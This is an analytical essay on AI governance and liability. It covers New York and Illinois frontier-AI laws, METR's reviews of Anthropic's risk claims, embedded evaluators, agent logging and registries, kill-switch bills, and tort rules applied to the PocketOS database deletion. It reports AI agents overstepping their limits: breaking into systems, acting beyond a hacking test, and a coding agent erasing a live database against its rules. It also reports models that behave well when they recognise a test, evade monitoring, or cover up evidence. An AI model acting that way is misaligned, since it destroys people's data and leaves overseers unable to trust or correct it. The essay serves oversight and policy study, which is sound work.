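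New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act uses the same revenue threshold, also requires published safety frameworks and allows 72 hours for reporting an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

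A $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company above the threshold, so these laws probably rely more on publicity than on punishment.

None of the three laws uses a single classification. The California framework must explain how the developer protects its model weights from theft, which treats the model as data. The report on each new model and the Illinois audits resemble a product's safety file. Other duties concern the model's conduct. Large developers in California must tell the state about catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, unless this happened in a test the developer designed to provoke it.

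That list is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, so the break-in at Hugging Face probably did not qualify on that ground. OpenAI might have had to report it as deception, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A short deadline also achieves little if nobody looks for incidents, because the deadline runs from when the developer discovers one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth break-in to the three that Anthropic had disclosed in July. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's internal checks, including its first search, missed it until August, when staff found it while collecting transcripts to share with METR for an outside review.

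An annual audit suits a product that changes slowly better than it suits an AI model, because the developer may replace the model before the auditor has finished. Illinois could reduce this problem by having auditors examine how the developer tests and monitors all its models, since those procedures last longer than any one model.

### What METR could and could not confirm

Auditors have already examined one developer's claims about its models' behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. It supports this by claiming that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from milder kinds.

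In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

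A judgment that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability may be right, but it is little evidence of how the model would behave if it had that ability, and it stops holding once the model gains it. METR's tests show how hard it is to tell when that has happened. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged, partly from a little extra evidence provided by Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably run frontier research projects of several weeks on its own.

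The October review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues assessed Anthropic's argument using only the internal version of its report, and did not search the logs themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different danger, that AI might take over research and development. It agreed that a catastrophe of that kind was very unlikely but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". With only the report to rely on, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning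 threshold.

These reviews make a good case for outside audits, because a company that reviews its own argument has little reason to look for the missing survey answer. They also show why reporting only a pass would mislead the public, since METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but rejected much of the support for them.

### A model that knows it is being tested

The British government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

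Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The figure also doesn't predict how often the hospital's assistant would misbehave, because the task was to hack something and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. But the result proves that the behavior can happen, which is reason enough to look for it elsewhere.

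A low violation rate in a test is harder to interpret, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1% of real tasks but recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see violations in only 0.1% of runs and underestimate the problem tenfold. In its report, Anthropic lists this as a limitation and acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

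A model can also mistake the real world for a test, as Claude sometimes did in the break-ins disclosed in July, and may then do things it would otherwise avoid.

One remedy is to examine ordinary use, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Claude found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewer belonged to the same family as the models involved in the incidents, and might share whatever tendency led them to excuse their own conduct. An independent auditor could check the review by reading a random sample of transcripts, including some that the search had not flagged.

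Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs. An outsider who receives only the finished model cannot check those procedures.

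### Auditors inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, on more limited terms. The update says evaluators should have expertise and own no shares in the company they examine.

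The first results tested the limits on publication. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

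The objection about trade secrets is serious, and giving auditors access creates a risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a developer could still keep its secrets from competitors if a regulator read the full version and the public read a redacted one. SB 53 goes part of the way. It lets a developer redact trade secrets from its published documents, but the developer must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the original text for five years.

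OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because a clean report means little if nobody knows what the auditors could not see. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment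 Pilot with OpenAI*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the program may satisfy a pledge that AI companies made to the White House, but says it falls short of Altman's promise. The companies also decide which auditors get access, so an auditor who hopes to return next year has a reason to soften criticism. A law could weaken that incentive by letting a regulator appoint the auditor.

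### Logs that tie each step to a person

Developers' own monitoring has flaws. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several. METR now wants companies to protect their monitoring tools like any other critical security system, because AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of misbehavior.

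At the hospital, the coding assistant should therefore not be able to edit its own log. Another machine should keep the log, and each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later alters the line about the allergy table, its code will no longer match the one stored in the next line.

Each entry should also record whose authority the agent was using. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing technical standards can show that software gave an agent permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted that authority. The assistant could delete the table because it had a working password for the patient database, but the password doesn't show whether the programmer was entitled to let it do so.

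Blycha and colleagues propose registering every agent to an identified person or company and checking its authority each time it acts. If the hospital's purchasing agent has a limit of $50,000, an order for $80,000 would fail the check and never reach the supplier. The hospital could also cancel the agent's authority, and every later check would fail. A program can easily compare a price with a limit, but deciding whether a message to a rival hospital amounts to price-fixing takes legal judgment, and a program that attempts it will sometimes be wrong.

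Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, has also called for registering and identifying autonomous agents. The staffing platform could then refuse any agent without a valid registration number, and the nurses could trace each number to a hospital. Lawbreakers will not register voluntarily, so a register works only if banks, cloud companies and trading platforms refuse unregistered agents. An agent could still get around these checks by posing as a human customer.

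The less ambitious Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology one year to publish standards for using AI agents securely. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the standards would cover tamper-proof logs, ways to verify what agents do, and a continuous inventory of every agent that an organization runs. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to comply. Voluntary standards can still affect lawsuits. For example, a hospital that kept no inventory would find it harder to convince a jury that it had taken reasonable care if a federal agency had recommended one.

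### Orders to switch a model off

In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order leading developers to take these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would also have to report incidents and could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

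Lieu compares the bill to crash testing for cars. The power resembles a product recall, except that it takes effect at once. It also takes the model away from customers who have done nothing wrong, as the June export order did. An order to slow a model or cut off one kind of use would do less harm to a hospital in the middle of a repair.

The "AI Kill Switch" bill leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, Rep. Ted Lieu calls these "a difficult problem" because people can change such a model however they like once they have it. A shutdown power therefore works on a model that its developer runs as a service, but not on copies that other people have downloaded.

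A government power to order shutdowns would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack in time either, because OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents were responsible. The government cannot order a company to switch off an agent that neither of them knows is misbehaving, so live monitoring has to be in place first.

### What the records cost and what they reveal

An agent's commands cost little to store but much more to read. If a person had spent five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic, the job would have taken nearly 400 people a full year. Audits of behavior on that scale need software to do most of the reading. They also need scarce experts, and METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months to pay for its work. The revenue threshold in the state laws is a reasonable way to deal with this expense for developers,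 but it doesn't help a small hospital, which would do better to buy an assistant that keeps proper logs than to build an audit department.

Detailed logs also create a privacy problem. If the assistant opens the allergy table and the log copies everything the assistant reads, the hospital has a second set of medical records, probably with weaker protection than the first. The log could instead record that the assistant read and deleted 4,000 rows, without including patients' names. A register of agents could likewise keep the owners' names confidential and release them only to a court or regulator, so that a woman who sends an agent to buy medicine doesn't have to identify herself to every pharmacy it visits.

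The hardest choice is how long to keep the logs. Privacy law favors deleting them early, but an injured patient may wait two years to sue. If the hospital kept its logs for only six months, the EU's minimum for high-risk systems, they would be gone before she sued and a court could not obtain them. The hospital could delete routine entries after a few months and keep any that record a deletion, a payment or a failed permission check until the deadline for lawsuits has passed.

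## Does the classification change who pays for the same accident?

Good logs can establish what an AI agent did, but they don't determine who pays for the damage. An accident in April 2026 is a useful test case because it closely resembles the deletion of the hospital's allergy table, and two of the companies involved published detailed accounts of it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April, it was using Cursor, a coding agent made by Anysphere and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test copy of its system. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent hit a mismatch in login credentials and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It found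 a token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data. In nine seconds, one command erased the working database and the backups stored with it.

On Saturday morning the rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data within about three days. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once he was in touch with Crane. Another victim seems to have been less lucky, according to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware).

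Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request from a program took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay for programs too. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, but Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed and Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to pick.

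The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. An explanation written after the event is weak evidence of what led to the command, but no one disputes that the agent issued it. Each of the three companies could easily have prevented the loss. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup elsewhere, Anysphere could have blocked the command, and Railway could have delayed it.

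### The same facts under each classification

If the law treats Claude as stored data, PocketOS has nobody to sue. The missing bookings were on Railway's disks, and nothing in the model's weights put them there or would help restore them.

If Cursor is a product, PocketOS can plausibly argue that it was defective, because a coding agent that blocked such deletions would have been safer and almost as useful. PocketOS could still get nothing, because American tort law often denies compensation for purely financial loss. It does so partly because one mistake can cost a great many businesses money, and partly because businesses can divide such risks by contract. PocketOS might reply that its data was property, but American courts have disagreed about whether erasing data counts as property damage. The EU's new directive would not help a European firm either, since it excludes businesses and data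 used for professional purposes.

Suing for negligence instead runs into the same obstacle, as Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains.

A court that judged the agent's conduct as it would a person's would find plenty to criticize. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. However, vicarious liability makes an employer pay for harm its worker does to others, and PocketOS was the company that had put the agent to work. PocketOS would recover its own losses only if the court saw Anysphere as the employer, like an agency that had sent a careless temp. The rental firms could more naturally sue PocketOS, but they would have to show that the agent committed a legal wrong, and a human programmer who carelessly wiped the database would often owe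 them nothing for lost business. Making the agent a legal person would not help PocketOS, because the agent owns nothing.

That leaves the contracts. An undated version of Anysphere's *Terms of Service* makes customers who turn on automatic execution of code "solely responsible" for the results, including data loss. It also caps Anysphere's total liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. For a hypothetical customer paying $200 a month, the cap would be $1,200. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such caps, for example when the company was grossly negligent, but PocketOS could not count on that. Railway's terms also limit its liability.

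PocketOS may have agreed to different terms. Under Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, which covers business customers, the customer bears the same risk, but Anysphere promises that the service will perform substantially as its documentation describes. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that "can stop" commands that might destroy live systems. A customer with that agreement could argue that Anysphere broke its promise, though Anysphere would answer that "can" doesn't mean "always will". This is still probably a better claim than any that depends on how Claude is classified.

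The rental firms were not parties to PocketOS's contracts with Anysphere and Railway, so the caps in those contracts may not bind them. The rule on financial loss still makes it hard for them to recover from either company, so their own contracts with PocketOS are the most likely route to compensation.

### The same deletion, with family photographs

Suppose instead that an agent with the same design made the same mistake as at PocketOS, but while tidying a family's online storage, and deleted 15 years of photographs. Suppose also that the software first went on sale in Europe in 2027. The parents could then claim restoration costs under the directive, whatever the company's terms of service said. They would have little to claim if a free backup restored everything, and national law would determine any compensation for sentimental value if the photographs were permanently lost. A mother who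 also worked as a wedding photographer could claim for the pictures of her children but not for those of her clients, even if one command had deleted both.

An American family would probably do little better than PocketOS. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law limits claims for emotional injury much as it limits claims for financial loss. Under terms like Anysphere's, a family paying $20 a month could recover at most $120.

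If the model is classified as a product, a European family has a claim but a European business does not. The patient who received the wrong drug is in a stronger position than either, because she was physically injured and never signed a contract with the developer.

### How liability changes what a company does

The rule on who pays also affects how likely the next accident is. The figures from here on are invented, except those from Ramakrishnan.

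A software firm runs an agent with access to a customer's database. A deletion would cost the customer $400,000 and has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year, so the average loss is $800 a year. For $300 a year, the firm could add a confirmation step that the agent cannot complete by itself, which would cut the chance to 1 in 5,000 and the average loss to $80. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected loss it prevents. By that test, a firm that leaves out the step is negligent, because the step costs $300 a year and prevents an expected loss of $720.

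The table gives the firm's average yearly cost under four rules. In the last row, the law holds only the AI liable, and the firm has given the AI $50,000.

| Rule | Firm's cost without the step | Firm's cost with the step | Firm's cheaper choice | Average loss left with the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $300 | Leave it out | $800 |
| Negligence | $800 | $300 | Add it | $80 |
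| Strict liability | $800 | $380 | Add it | $0 |
| AI alone liable | $100 | $310 | Leave it out | $700 |

Liability first affects how much care the firm takes. Negligence and strict liability both lead it to add the confirmation step. If a rare accident happens anyway, the customer pays for it under negligence and the firm pays under strict liability. Strict liability also gives the firm a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of. If one of its engineers found a $30 check that would halve the remaining $80, the firm would save $10 by adopting it. Under negligence, it would gain nothing unless it expected a judge or jury to ask about that check.

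Without any liability, a customer who knew the step was missing could pay the firm to add it, since the step is worth $720 to the customer. Such bargains are the usual defense of leaving business losses to contract. But Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

The liability rule also affects how many AI agents the firm uses. Suppose one more agent, with the confirmation step, would earn the firm $50 a year after costs and expose a customer to the remaining $80 of risk. The firm would run it under negligence, because somebody else bears the $80, but not under strict liability, because the firm would bear it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has used this kind of argument to support strict liability for advanced AI.

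Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find a company negligent for releasing a dangerous model, even if it took care in doing so. That is convincing for a model that encourages teenagers to kill themselves. But he also accepts that few if any judges would let a jury blame a truck driver for choosing a longer route because it was prettier, and running one more coding agent looks much like that choice. His argument about benefits that a company cannot charge for is better. If the additional agent also saved strangers $60 a year by repairing free software they use, it would produce $110 of benefit for $80 of risk, but strict liability would still stop the firm from running it.

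The third effect arises when the AI cannot pay for the whole loss. If it has $50,000 and the loss is $400,000, the customer is left $350,000 short. The firm also has little reason to add the confirmation step, which would cost $300 and reduce the average payout by only $90.

A company may also have too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. The more dangerous release is also more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has a financial reason to choose the more dangerous release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, in which case it would avoid bankruptcy.

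This advantage nearly disappears in the database example. Under negligence, the $300 confirmation step is worth buying for a firm with more than $150,000 of assets, compared with about $167,000 under strict liability. Few firms have assets between those figures. The difference is much greater in Ramakrishnan's case because the precaution there makes the disaster smaller but no less likely.

### Does the liability rule matter more than the label?

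Ramakrishnan wants negligence to be the main rule for companies that develop AI models. He objects that product liability doesn't cover harm from stolen weights or from agents that a developer uses only internally. He also sees serious conceptual problems in making developers vicariously liable for the "torts" of their models. His objection to product liability is sound but doesn't apply to PocketOS, since Anysphere sells Cursor to the public. PocketOS's difficulty is that product liability limits recovery for financial loss, and negligence law does too.

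Ramakrishnan would change that limit. Courts would require developers to take care not to cause financial or emotional harm through a model that behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. They could also extend the duty to behavior that violates clear expectations of safety. PocketOS would have a weak case on the first ground, because a human contractor who wrongly guessed that he was deleting test data would look careless rather than criminal. It would have a good case on the second, because nobody expects a coding agent to erase a live database over a login problem. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction, without expert evidence about what the developer did wrong. These changes would help the rental firms most, because PocketOS would still have to get past the cap in its contract.

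He also notes that lawsuits discourage companies from investigating their own risks and publishing what they find. Neither negligence nor strict liability solves this problem. A cautious lawyer might have held back a document like Railway's frank description of its missing delay.

Kyle Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make the rule depend on the kind of harm. Manufacturers and deployers would pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI systems, whoever was at fault, through a scheme modeled on workers' compensation. He sets three conditions for this:

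- the company can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else who would respond to the cost;
- consumers have little incentive to avoid risky products, partly because health insurers don't charge them more for using AI;
- the accidents that remain are separate enough from one another for the company to insure against them.

The patient would receive fixed benefits without proving carelessness, but would give up her right to sue. PocketOS would get nothing from this scheme because nobody was hurt. Its case also fits the second condition badly, since a business that stands to lose $400,000 has a strong reason to keep a backup. For AI that gives financial or legal services, Logue favors other rules, including strict liability for failures of execution. A deletion that nobody ordered is more like an unordered trade than bad investment advice, so a court might be tempted to apply strict liability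 here too, though Logue proposes it for a different kind of service.

His first condition also shows a limit of the debate about labels. Railway could probably have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, since it had already built the 48-hour delay for its website and one change protected all its customers. But Railway was involved as a storage provider, so no classification of Claude would change its duties.

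Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, likewise reject a single rule. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation according to the use of the AI and the type of harm. They also argue that courts can often avoid the question of how a model works by asking whether the defendant behaved reasonably. That approach would work for both PocketOS and the allergy table. The disadvantage is that a developer who sells the same agent to hospitals, rental firms and families would have to price it without knowing which rule would govern its next mistake.

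Zachary Henderson's *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for all AI harms. He points out that an AI-enabled treadmill is not as dangerous as a demolition robot, and that negligence and product liability have adapted to new technology before. He adds that no current theory of tort law could justify one system for AI and another for everything else. The PocketOS accident supports this last point. Railway's system treated the agent's request as it would have treated one from an ordinary script. If strict liability covered only AI, the victim's compensation would depend on whether an agent or a badly written script had sent the command.

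One possible answer is Abdelwahab's claim that agents move faster than people and that their actions are more loosely connected to what someone asked for. If agents turn out to delete databases much more often than scripts do, a stricter rule for agents would be easier to defend. But that would be an argument about risky uses of AI, and it would not extend to the treadmill.

Henderson looks to insurance for harms that tort law leaves uncompensated. In the invented example, a customer might pay $100 a year to insure against the remaining $80 of average loss. An insurer could charge far more if the firm had no confirmation step, and the higher price would give the customer the warning that PocketOS never had. But the insurer would need to know how often agents delete databases to set those prices, and companies that quietly restore a backup have little reason to tell anyone.
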